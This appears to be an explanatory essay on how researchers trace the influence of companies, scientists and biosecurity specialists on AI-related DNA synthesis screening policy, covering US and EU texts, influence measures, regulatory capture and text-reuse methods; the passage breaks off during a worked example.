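# Methods for Tracing Stakeholder Influence on AI Biosecurity Policy Text

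## The policy texts and the records they leave

AI biosecurity policy consists of the orders, guidance, funding conditions and draft laws that governments use to try to stop artificial intelligence from making biological weapons easier to build. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, much of it is American, and companies, academic scientists and biosecurity specialists have all tried to shape its wording. Tracing stakeholder influence means finding out whether one of these outside groups caused a particular provision to read as it does. A provision is a single requirement, definition or number, such as the length of DNA that a supplier must check.

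Researchers trace stakeholder influence on policy text in four main ways. They compare texts, test rival explanations of a decision against evidence about each step (process tracing), interview people who took part, and obtain government records. All four depend on what the drafters left behind, which varies a great deal between kinds of document.

### Where AI and biology meet

Two kinds of AI tool raise biosecurity concerns. General-purpose language models can answer questions about laboratory methods, and the fear is that they will give novices advice that used to require a trained colleague. Biological design tools propose new proteins, or even whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Neither kind of tool makes anything physical, so someone still has to turn the sequence into a molecule, and laboratories commonly do that by ordering synthetic DNA from a company. *Nucleic acid synthesis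 screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, which is why documents about AI contain clauses about DNA suppliers.

The check at that chokepoint is nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) synthesis screening, which has two parts. In sequence screening, the supplier's software compares stretches of the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The shortest stretch the software must catch is the screening window, measured in nucleotides, the letters of the sequence, or in base pairs for double-stranded DNA. A match goes to a human expert. In customer screening, the supplier verifies who is buying and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it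 to the authorities. Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because they print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where the sequence goes unchecked unless the machine itself screens it.

Each step needs a number or a definition, and each choice has a drawback for someone. A shorter window catches more but raises more false alarms, which experts must spend time reviewing. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by three RAND researchers, notes that this labour has become a larger share of suppliers' costs as the price of DNA has fallen. A longer window can miss short sequences. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered 78 base pairs of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had them delivered to a house in London. Three years later, the US government proposed a window of 200 base pairs.

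AI also puts pressure on the database side. In October 2025 a team with members from Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers and several security organisations showed that AI protein design could get dangerous sequences past some screening tools. The team also helped produce a software patch, and the patched tools missed 3% of the malicious orders.

Not every specialist thinks the chokepoint deserves so much weight. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch (*Science*'s report is relayed in Chinese in 王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She supports screening as one tool among many. The disagreement matters for tracing because someone who wants less emphasis on screening may still have firm views on how to word a screening rule.

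### The texts in order

American screening policy began as voluntary guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2010 and broadened considerably in October 2023. Later that month, President Biden made screening part of AI policy through *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order covers AI in general, but its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire biological weapons. It also directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and federal research funders to make compliance a condition of their grants. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

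OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and revised it that September. The framework applied to anyone who spent federal life-science money on synthetic DNA. Such buyers are roughly three-quarters of US customers, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages OSTP planned, with a screening window of 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and one of 50 from October 2026.

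On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump signed an order that reopened the whole framework. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), or Executive Order 14292, mostly concerns experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. Section 4(b) gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 framework, and section 5 called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding.

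These orders are worth reading in the original because the secondary literature gets small details wrong. Epstein and colleagues write that the May 2025 order rescinded the framework, but its wording is "revise or replace". *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* states that the same order revoked Executive Order 14110, which had already been revoked in January. A summary would also hide how much wording the two administrations' orders share. Both ask for a framework that encourages "providers of synthetic nucleic acid sequences to implement comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, an identical run of twelve words. The drafters of the second order could have copied this phrase from the first, so no stakeholder needed to lobby for it in 2025.

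In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of intended policies with no legal force of its own. The plan kept synthesis screening among its priorities. A year later the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that also has an AI component, judging by the title of Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The replacement for the 2024 framework had still not appeared.

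The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. That was 15 months past the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. NSTM-6 requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers and takes full effect in October 2027.

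It does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and it would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its session ends in early January 2027.

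The UK government published DNA screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. Two years later, Mehta and Hopkins still list it as voluntary, with no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models rather than DNA. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess and reduce certain severe risks, including biological weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act as passed lets the Commission enforce those duties from August 2026. A separate EU proposal, the Biotech Act, would make DNA screening compulsory and is expected to be adopted in 2027.

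### How each kind of text gets written

Scholars of influence are most familiar with notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lays down for most binding rules by US federal agencies. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Anyone may send comments, which go into a docket, the official public file of the rulemaking. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons, and courts can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. For major rules, an office of the White House budget agency also reviews the draft and publishes a log of the outsiders who came to discuss it. A researcher can therefore compare the proposed and final rules, see what people asked for in between, and read the agency's stated reasons for accepting or rejecting those requests.

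Executive orders, by contrast, are directives from the president to officials in the executive branch, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. White House staff usually write them in consultation with agencies, Justice Department lawyers check their form and legality, and the public sees the text once the president has signed it. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency". In Executive Order 14110, Biden told agencies to consider, "as feasible", the views of industry, academia and civil society when they carried the order out, but this instruction does not show whose views went into the order itself.

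Agency guidance is non-binding advice written by one agency or a committee drawn from several, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue it without public comment. HHS nevertheless published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) as a draft in November 2009, with 60 days for comment, and addressed the objections in the final notice of October 2010. According to Epstein and colleagues, some commenters called the 200-base-pair window too short and others called it arbitrary. HHS conceded that it was arbitrary but refused to lengthen it. It recommended screening all double-stranded orders, whatever their length, and kept 200 base pairs as the size of hidden fragment that the software had to be able to find. It also turned down requests to cover short single-stranded DNA, saying that building a pathogen from such pieces was harder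 and that screening them would burden their makers more.

HHS began revising that guidance with a request for information, a government call for written views that is often issued before any draft exists. The request, published in August 2020, contained 25 questions, including whether to go beyond double-stranded DNA and whether to widen the list of dangerous sequences. HHS posted the full replies and a summary online. It published a draft in April 2022, posted the comments on that as well, and issued the final version in October 2023. OSTP also used a request for information for the AI Action Plan in early 2025 and published the more than 10,000 responses, but it never released a draft of the plan. A researcher can compare the responses with the final plan but has no intermediate text to examine.

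Members of Congress and their staff write bills with professional legislative drafters, often using language from outside Congress. Nobody has to disclose where the language came from. The text becomes public when the bill is introduced, as does each amended version after that. Lobbyists must report which bills they worked on, but not what wording they wanted.

The EU code was negotiated. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs, and they produced three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Between drafts, roughly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society sent written feedback and attended meetings, and the model developers had their own workshops. Researchers can date a change to within a few months by comparing successive drafts, but most of the feedback is unpublished.

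The table lists the records that each kind of text leaves for researchers. "On request" means that a freedom-of-information law or its equivalent gives the public a right to request them, subject to exemptions that can be broad.

| Text | Public draft | Published comments | Reasoned response | Meeting logs | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, with court review | Yes, for major rules | On request |
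| HHS guidance, 2010 | Yes | Summarised in the final notice | Yes | No | On request |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Yes | Yes, in two rounds | In part | No | On request |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | April version serves as one | No | No | No | On request |
| Executive Orders 14110 and 14292 | No | No | No | No | Not from the president's closest staff; agencies' copies on request |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | Yes, but written before any draft | No | No | On request, from OSTP |
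| NSTM-6, 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known | On request, from agencies |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Every version since introduction | Hearing testimony, if any | No | No, only lobbying reports by bill | No, Congress is exempt |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes, three | Mostly summaries | In part, in chairs' notes | In part | On request |

### A record that thins as the rules harden

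The best-studied methods of tracing influence were developed for notice-and-comment rulemaking. In a standard design, researchers compare the proposed rule with the final rule and use the comments to work out whose requests account for the differences. No AI biosecurity text in the table has the full set of records that this design requires. The nearest matches are the two HHS guidance documents, both of which were voluntary. Fewer records were made public once the government began tying funding to screening in 2024.

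The reason is that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to grants and contracts from notice and comment, and both the 2024 framework and NSTM-6 work by attaching conditions to federal research money. HHS committed in 1971 to using notice and comment for its grant rules anyway, but it withdrew that commitment in March 2025. So the government can set a condition that reaches about three-quarters of the market without opening a docket.

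An interagency committee wrote the 2024 framework, and OSTP took feedback through an email address with no promise of a reply. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin-producing organism, while the September version covered only genes from regulated agents that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues attribute the narrowing to stakeholder feedback and regard it as a significant break with a decade of earlier policy. Had this been a notice-and-comment rule, a reader could have looked up who asked for the change and how the agency responded. Comparing the two versions shows that the text changed, but identifying who asked for the change requires other sources.

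Some of the records for NSTM-6 come from the organisations that sent recommendations. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compiled recommendations for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together university and industry researchers. The main one was that federal grantees should have to buy from suppliers whose screening had passed a third-party test. A month later Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). These documents are useful but self-selected, because organisations that want credit for their advice will post it, while companies that prefer to keep their positions private can give theirs by telephone. For example, Mehta and Hopkins cite confidential conversations with the leaders of two industry bodies when they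 write that industry's support for binding rules depends on the details.

Some of the secrecy also has a security rationale. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, meaning that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. An agency that took the same view would have grounds for withholding the technical exchanges that a researcher most wants to read.

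The NTI commentary urges Congress to pass legislation requiring the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules for all suppliers within a year of enactment. Such rules would ordinarily go through notice and comment, which would produce the first full docket in the field.

### The three groups of stakeholders

A stakeholder is any outside party with a position on the text. Three groups matter most in this field.

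Companies include AI developers, DNA suppliers, and firms that sell screening software or benchtop machines. Their interests differ. A rule about DNA orders costs an AI developer nothing and may even take some pressure off its own models. A DNA supplier has to pay to comply, but the rule can also hurt its less careful competitors. Mehta and Hopkins report broad industry support for binding requirements, and they warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. DNA suppliers also began writing rules before the government did. Five of them announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a common screening protocol on 19 November 2009, eight days before HHS published its first draft.

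Academic scientists are mostly buyers of the DNA, and their universities answer for breaches of a grant condition, so the scientists tend to care about delay, paperwork and which sequences count as dangerous. A few have advocated screening from early on, including the Harvard biologist George Church, who circulated a proposal in 2004 to screen all orders for resemblance to regulated pathogens.

Biosecurity specialists work mainly on preventing deliberate or accidental biological harm, usually at a think tank, foundation or university centre such as NTI, Sentinel Bio or the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

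People and organisations often belong to more than one of these groups. Google DeepMind has its own biosecurity team, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents that team's method for watermarking AI-designed proteins on a specialist organisation's blog. Kevin Esvelt would count as an academic scientist because he is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he also set up a foundation that provides free screening software, and he is among the best-known campaigners for stricter screening. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium helped the government's standards institute collect stakeholders' views on the 2024 framework, then submitted recommendations for its replacement. The Johns Hopkins centre ran the website that listed suppliers who said they complied with the framework. In June 2026 AI company leaders, life scientists, security experts and former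 White House officials all signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

The field's historians are also participants. Gerald Epstein, the RAND history's lead author, co-wrote a 2007 report that set out options for governing DNA synthesis, including mandatory order screening. Drew Endy, now at Stanford, was another co-author, and he told *Science* in November 2026 that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. A study that grouped people only by their present employer would separate the two and would not show that they had worked on the same report. It is safer to record what each person was doing, and for whom, at the time of each intervention.

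## What it means to influence a provision

A record of who intervened, and when, shows only who might have influenced a provision. A stakeholder did influence it if, without the stakeholder's action, the provision would have been different or absent. Because this test is counterfactual, all the evidence is indirect. Nobody can rerun the drafting of the 2024 screening framework without outside feedback to see whether the window would still be 50 nucleotides.

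A usable claim of influence specifies an action, a provision and the text that would otherwise have appeared. "DNA suppliers influenced the framework" is too vague to check. A researcher would know which records could refute a more specific claim, such as this invented one: "A supplier's email in June 2024 led OSTP to cover only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, when it would otherwise have kept the broader April definition."

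*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses a slightly different definition, which Nagel proposed in 1975. Nagel defined influence as a causal link between an actor's preferences and an outcome, so an actor can have influence without doing anything. The two definitions usually lead to the same conclusion, but they differ when officials guess what a group wants and act on the guess.

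Neither definition equates influence with winning. Dür points out that a group that fails to get what it asked for may still have prevented something worse, because other groups were pushing the opposite way. For example, a supplier that wanted a 200-nucleotide window and got 50 was influential if officials would otherwise have chosen 30.

### Five things often mistaken for influence

Access (a meeting, a phone call or a seat on a working group) gives a stakeholder the chance to influence a text. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Chuck Downing and two other business-school researchers, describes using a language model to compare more than 65,000 comment letters with the rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and adopted. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 percentage points more likely to hold views that agreed with the proposed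 rule. The meetings may have changed the proposals, but officials may also prefer to meet people they already agree with, and a firm that can get a meeting probably has other advantages.

Acknowledgement, meaning a mention in the government's own explanation of a text, is easy to find but also easy to overrate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they wanted. HHS did something similar in 2010, when it agreed with commenters that its 200-base-pair window was arbitrary but kept it. Influence can also go unacknowledged. OSTP published no reasoned response to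 feedback on its 2024 framework, so anyone who did change it got no public credit.

Preference attainment is the degree to which the final text matches what a stakeholder asked for, whatever the cause. The claim that the 2023 order matched all of a RAND official's recommendations describes preference attainment. It would still be true if the White House had reached all those positions by itself.

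A stakeholder has a reputation for influence when other people believe it is influential. That belief may rest on good evidence or on a single well-known victory from a decade ago.

Authorship of the words does not establish who persuaded officials to adopt a requirement, though it is the most tempting of the five to rely on because a matching sentence looks like strong evidence. Officials may borrow a think tank's sentence to express a requirement they had already settled on, or put a company's idea in their own words after the company persuaded them. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, built software that matches lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches and proposed amendments. They treat a match as a sign that the lobby and the politician probably hold similar views on an issue, and they warn users not to infer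 that the lobby influenced the politician.

### How political scientists measure influence

For a long time, many scholars avoided the question. Dür cites a 2008 review by David Lowery and colleagues that found hardly any research on how lobbying affects policy in the European Union. Lowery was also sceptical of treating lobbying activity as a sign of influence, since groups lobby for other reasons, such as attracting and keeping members. For example, a think tank may publish recommendations on DNA screening partly for its donors.

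Dür sorts the studies that do exist by three methods: preference attainment, attributed influence and process tracing.

To measure preference attainment, a researcher records what each group wanted and how far the outcome was from it. The simplest score is the distance |*p* − *f*| between the group's preferred value *p* and the final value *f*. Schneider and Baltz, who studied 15 European legislative proposals, also accounted for the government's starting position, *s*. Their score is |*p* − *s*| − |*p* − *f*|, which is positive when the policy moved towards the group's preference. In an invented example, officials begin with a 200-nucleotide window and finish with 50, so *s* = 200 and *f* = 50.

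| Group's request | Distance from final text | Movement towards the group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 nucleotides | 20 | 170 − 20 = 150 |
| 50 nucleotides | 0 | 150 − 0 = 150 |
| 200 nucleotides | 150 | 0 − 150 = −150 |

The group that asked for 50 did best by distance, but it ties with the group that asked for 30 by movement. Neither measure shows who did the persuading. The group that asked for 30 may have done all of it, while the group that asked for 50 sent one late letter. The group that asked for 200 does badly on both measures, although it may be why the window is not 30. Dür notes that measuring closeness penalises groups with extreme demands. One study compared countries in pairs by whose position was nearer the final text of the 1992 climate convention. It rated the United States as much less influential than the EU or Japan and only slightly more influential than the oil exporters.

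The scores also depend on what would have happened without an agreement, which political scientists call the reversion point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of groups' success differ depending on whether researchers account for it. For the 2026 screening policy, the reversion point could be the 2024 framework or no federal requirement. A supplier might look successful when measured against one but not the other.

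Where positions are not numbers, researchers have to infer them from documents or interviews. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, Heike Klüver (2009) proposed using computers to estimate positions from the groups' own texts, then comparing the estimates with the final policy to identify the winners. This makes it practical to cover many groups, but it captures the positions they choose to state. A group that would be happy with 50 may ask for 30 as a bargaining move.

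Preference attainment works even when all the lobbying was secret, because researchers need to know only what stakeholders wanted and what the outcome was. Its weakness is that it leaves out everything in between. The CLS Blue Sky Blog study covers roughly 395,000 separate positions on SEC rules, but the researchers still say that they measured alignment, not the causal effect of the letters.

Attributed influence, a term from James March in 1955, is measured by asking people how influential groups were. Researchers can survey the groups about themselves and their rivals, or survey outside experts. Respondents can take every channel into account, including private ones. But an association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complained about the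 other's power. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Even an accurate ranking of "influential organisations" does not show which provision any of them changed.

Process tracing follows one decision step by step, covering what a group wanted, whom it reached, and how officials responded. Dür considers it likely to underestimate influence, because a researcher who finds no document recording a group's influence may wrongly conclude that it had none. Preference attainment tends to overestimate influence. The obvious remedy is to combine methods, as Arts and Verschuren did with an instrument that compares a group's view of its own influence with other participants' views and the researcher's analysis of the process. This helps when the answers agree, but Dür admits that there is no settled way to reconcile them when they conflict.

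The choice of method and sample can reverse a general conclusion. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares two major American studies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent relationship between lobbying resources and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls and found that the positions of leading interest groups helped predict what government did. Halpin and Fraussen (2017) agree with other scholars that influence is best measured issue by issue, and Klüver expects it to depend strongly on the issue and not just on the group. For a detailed policy text, even the issue is too large a unit, because a supplier can lose on customer checks and win on record-keeping in the same document.

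### Four levels of a text

Stakeholders can influence a text by putting a topic on the agenda, getting a provision included, setting a number or definition, or choosing the wording. Each of these four levels of influence requires its own evidence.

Evidence that someone influenced the policy agenda does not show that they influenced a provision's wording, or vice versa. If a historian established that US officials took up DNA order screening because of George Church's 2004 proposal, that would show influence on the agenda, but it would not explain why HHS chose 200 base pairs five years later. Similarly, whoever coined the phrase "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" for the 2023 order may well have determined part of the 2025 order's wording without having any say in the decision to reopen the framework.

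A stakeholder can also lose at one level and win at the next. A company that opposes a reporting duty may fail to keep it out of the text, then persuade officials to define a reportable order so narrowly that the duty hardly ever applies. A study of who got provisions included would count the company as a loser, while a study of definitions would count it as a winner. The company's costs would depend mostly on the definition.

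Researchers disagree about how much influence such victories show. Dür describes a case study by Michalowitz in which an oil companies' forum blocked a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it had wanted. Michalowitz still judged the forum not very influential, because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Michalowitz's standard would be hard to defend for screening policy, where much of the dispute is about technical questions such as the length of a window.

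The levels often correspond to different stages of drafting. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they had already got what they wanted into the proposal. The SEC figures show a similar pattern. Firms were about 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the text at the proposal stage, but only about 1.2 points more likely to agree with provisions that the SEC went on to adopt. Someone who studied only the later stage would think firms barely mattered, although the figures cannot establish that firms caused the earlier agreement.

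### Five hypothetical cases

These cases are invented, but each could easily arise in AI biosecurity policy.

Suppose officials agree on 1 June that suppliers must keep order records for eight years. On 10 June a university association writes to ask for exactly eight years, and the policy comes out in July. The letter predates publication and matches the policy, but it did not influence the provision because officials had already decided. A dated internal draft would establish that the decision came first, and an official's calendar or recollection might be enough if no draft survives. The researcher should still ask whether the association made the same request by telephone in May. If it did, the researcher should test whether the call influenced the provision, since the letter only repeated the request.

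*An official asks an ally to submit a comment.* An official wants benchtop synthesizers to screen every sequence, but colleagues are unconvinced. The official asks a friend at a think tank to send a comment supporting the requirement, and it goes in. If the comment persuaded the colleagues, the think tank influenced the provision, even though the idea came from inside government. If the colleagues had already agreed and the official only wanted something to cite, the think tank did not. Comparing texts would be misleading because both cases would show a request followed by a matching change. Emails could reveal the invitation. To find out whether the comment changed anyone's mind, a researcher would need records of the internal discussion or interviews with the colleagues who had resisted.

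A large DNA supplier and a biosecurity institute might both ask for a 50-nucleotide window and get it. If officials would have acted on either request alone, the two groups influenced the provision jointly, and neither deserves sole credit. Applied to each group separately, the counterfactual test would imply that neither had influence, because removing one request changes nothing, even though removing both would have changed the number. If officials were instead waiting for industry and specialists to agree, each request was necessary and each group had influence. Officials may also have listened to the supplier and ignored the institute. The public record would look the same in all three cases. A memo explaining why the officials were persuaded could distinguish them, as could interviews in which several officials independently say what they would have done with only one request.

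*A company gets a provision removed before any draft is public.* An early internal draft requires every benchtop machine to report its output to a central log. A manufacturer persuades officials that this would expose customers' research, and they delete the requirement. The company had complete influence over the provision, but comparing published texts cannot detect this influence by omission because no outsider ever saw the requirement. Preference attainment could in principle detect it, but only if the researcher thought to list the missing log as an issue. Dür similarly notes that studies that choose their issues from the European Commission's published proposals leave out whatever lobbyists had already stopped, and so underestimate influence. The SEC researchers could study omissions only because the SEC publishes its proposals first. They found that ordinary investors' views agreed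 more with what the agency dropped than with what it adopted. NSTM-6 had no known public draft, so the evidence would have to come from internal drafts or from people who had read them. An internal draft would show that the requirement once existed, but the researcher would still need to show that the company caused its removal.

*Officials anticipate an objection that nobody voiced.* In a hypothetical case, drafters consider making scientists justify every order of synthetic DNA above a certain length, but leave the idea out because they expect universities to protest. On Nagel's definition the universities had influence, because their preferences changed the outcome. On the stricter test they had influence only if something they did earlier, such as a campaign against a similar rule, made the officials wary. If the officials worked out for themselves that the rule would be unpopular, no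 stakeholder's action caused the omission. Dür's real example is the European Commission, which probably shapes its farm reform proposals with the farm lobbies' reaction in mind. Anyone can claim that officials anticipated objections to any provision, since the absence of lobbying then counts as confirmation. A researcher should therefore ask for positive evidence, ideally a document in which officials mentioned the expected objection while they were drafting. Interviews are weaker evidence, because an official may come up with the reason afterwards.

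### Agreement is not capture

Capture is a more serious charge than influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone alleging capture to offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A company can therefore influence a provision without capture, for example by correcting a technical error that would have made screening worse.

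The public-interest requirement adds a second counterfactual. Engstrom (2013) observes in *Corralling Capture* that one has to know what regulation in the public interest would have looked like, and that people can defend almost any policy as serving the public interest. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suggested in ProMarket using the statute's purpose as a benchmark. This helps little with the federal screening framework, which rests on executive orders and funding conditions while Congress is still considering screening bills.

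Carpenter's best-known warning is that agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes does not establish capture. The argument has four premises:

1. Capture is a claim about causes: the industry's actions moved the policy.
2. A captured policy will tend to match the industry's wishes.
3. Other causes also produce policies that match the industry's wishes.
4. Evidence that several causes would produce equally well cannot tell us which of them was at work.

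Agreement between a stakeholder's position and a provision is therefore not enough to show influence. The inference depends mostly on the third premise. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2013) lists several other explanations for such agreement: officials may be representing the people who elected the government, they may have sound reasons to treat some firms differently, or the industry's interests and the public's may coincide.

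*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) supports the premise with a mathematical model of a regulator deciding when to approve a drug whose danger is unknown. The harm observed by time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*), where *μ* is the drug's true rate of harm, *σ* is the amount of noise in the evidence and *z*(*t*) is a random term averaging zero. Waiting improves the regulator's estimate of *μ*, which matters because an approval is hard to reverse, but it also annoys patients. The regulator therefore approves once the benefit of approval outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

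No firm in this model has political power, but firms that submit many products still get faster decisions because the regulator is less uncertain about them. This holds even for firms with below-average reputations for safety. The first firm to offer a treatment for a disease also waits less time than later firms with better drugs. Large, established companies are more likely to have both advantages, so an outsider would see a regulator that favours big business and might well suspect capture. George Stigler, the economist who made capture theory famous, recommended that inference when he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

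If large DNA suppliers find the new screening certification rules easier to meet than small suppliers do, they may have lobbied for that result. But officials who cared only about reliable screening could have written the same rules.

Some critics think Carpenter and Moss set too strict a standard for capture. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they cannot point to a single undisputed case. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the bigger problem. In a chapter of their book, Susan Webb Yackee uses a looser test. As Wallach describes it, she infers capture when an industry's participation in rulemaking is sustained and disproportionate, and the industry consistently shifts the results in a direction that other political actors seem to oppose.

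If a company takes a side on ten contested provisions and wins all ten, luck is a poor explanation, since the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024 if each outcome were an independent coin toss. But even a long run of wins cannot rule out that officials shared the company's outlook from the start, because they would then have sided with it every time anyway. Wallach's objection to Yackee is that business may have been winning the arguments on their merits. That is a good objection to a finding of capture but not to a finding of influence, since a company that changes officials' minds with a good argument has still changed the text.

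Stakeholders' wins are the most informative about influence when officials initially disagreed with them, because a shared outlook cannot easily explain a reversal. Finding these cases requires a record of the officials' initial position. OSTP's April 2024 framework is one of the few such records in this field, and the narrower definition that followed in September is a single example of such a reversal.

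## Text-reuse analysis

In text-reuse analysis, a researcher searches a policy text and stakeholders' submissions for identical or nearly identical wording, then tries to work out how it came to be in both. Comparing OSTP's April and September 2024 frameworks to see what changed is a simple form of this analysis that doesn't use outside documents. Because the method needs only documents, it requires the fewest resources of the four methods and is the easiest to apply to thousands of stakeholders. A long match is strong evidence that two texts are connected, but both may have taken the words from another source, so it is only weak evidence that the stakeholder influenced the policy text.

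### Origins in copied bills

The method developed in the study of legislation, where copying is normal. Members of Congress reintroduce failed bills and incorporate small bills into large ones, so a bill's wording can show where its ideas came from. Wilkerson and colleagues used this in 2015 to trace earlier bills into the Affordable Care Act, and Linder and colleagues later compared bills from different state legislatures. Both teams used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences, a problem much like the one DNA suppliers' screening software solves.

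Drafters also reorder and reword what they borrow, which the algorithm handles badly. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with language models trained on 4,721 pairs of subsections, which people labeled on a five-step scale from identical to unrelated. The scale separates "identical" from "almost identical" because a single word can change the policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption".

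Public comments pose a different problem because there are so many of them. Judge-Lord (2024), in *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis*, collected 58 million comments on US federal rules, 99% of them in the 816 dockets that organised campaigns had targeted. Software groups comments that share text, and people read one from each group. They record who is behind it and what it asks for, and score its success from −2 to 2 by how far the change from draft to final rule met the request. They also copy out its main requests word for word. Software then gives the same codes to any unread comment that contains those strings. About 13,000 hand-coded comments yielded codes for 41 million. The success score still measures preference attainment, so it has the weaknesses of that approach.

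### From documents to matches

A study starts by collecting every version of the policy, every submission and the earlier official texts on the same subject. Gaps in this collection bias all the later analysis. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found that 57% of 786,197 comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency consisted only of an attached file. Many organisations comment this way, so a researcher who downloads only the text typed into the web form will miss many of their submissions. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 of the 1,769 attachments they sampled.

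The researcher then cleans the files, converting them to plain text and removing page headers and duplicates. Judge-Lord deletes every ten-word run that a comment shares with the proposed rule, because commenters often quote the passage they are arguing about. If a comment still shares a ten-word run with at least 99 others, he treats it as a form letter and keeps one copy.

Comparing whole documents is not very useful, since one borrowed sentence is hard to detect in a 200-page rule. Fan and Yao split rules into single obligations, each with an actor, a word such as "must", an action and an object, while Kim and colleagues used subsections. For a screening policy, the natural unit is the provision, and the researcher also has to split the submissions into separate requests.

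Software scores each request against each provision, and the researcher discounts stock phrases and reads the best matches by hand. Judge-Lord gives an example of why the reading matters. Several organisations asked the US tax authority to exempt certain betting from its internet gambling rules, in similar language that always mentioned dog racing. The one that wanted an exemption for "pari-mutuel wagering" got it, but the others, which wanted one for dog racing, did not. They had all been mistakenly grouped into one coalition, and the error was found only because an automatic check flagged the coalition for its members' very different results.

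### Scoring a match

Five invented sentences are enough to show how the main measures work. Each has twelve words.

- **A**, a trade association's request: *Suppliers must keep records of every synthetic DNA order for eight years.*
- **B**, the final provision: *Suppliers must keep records of every flagged DNA order for eight years.*
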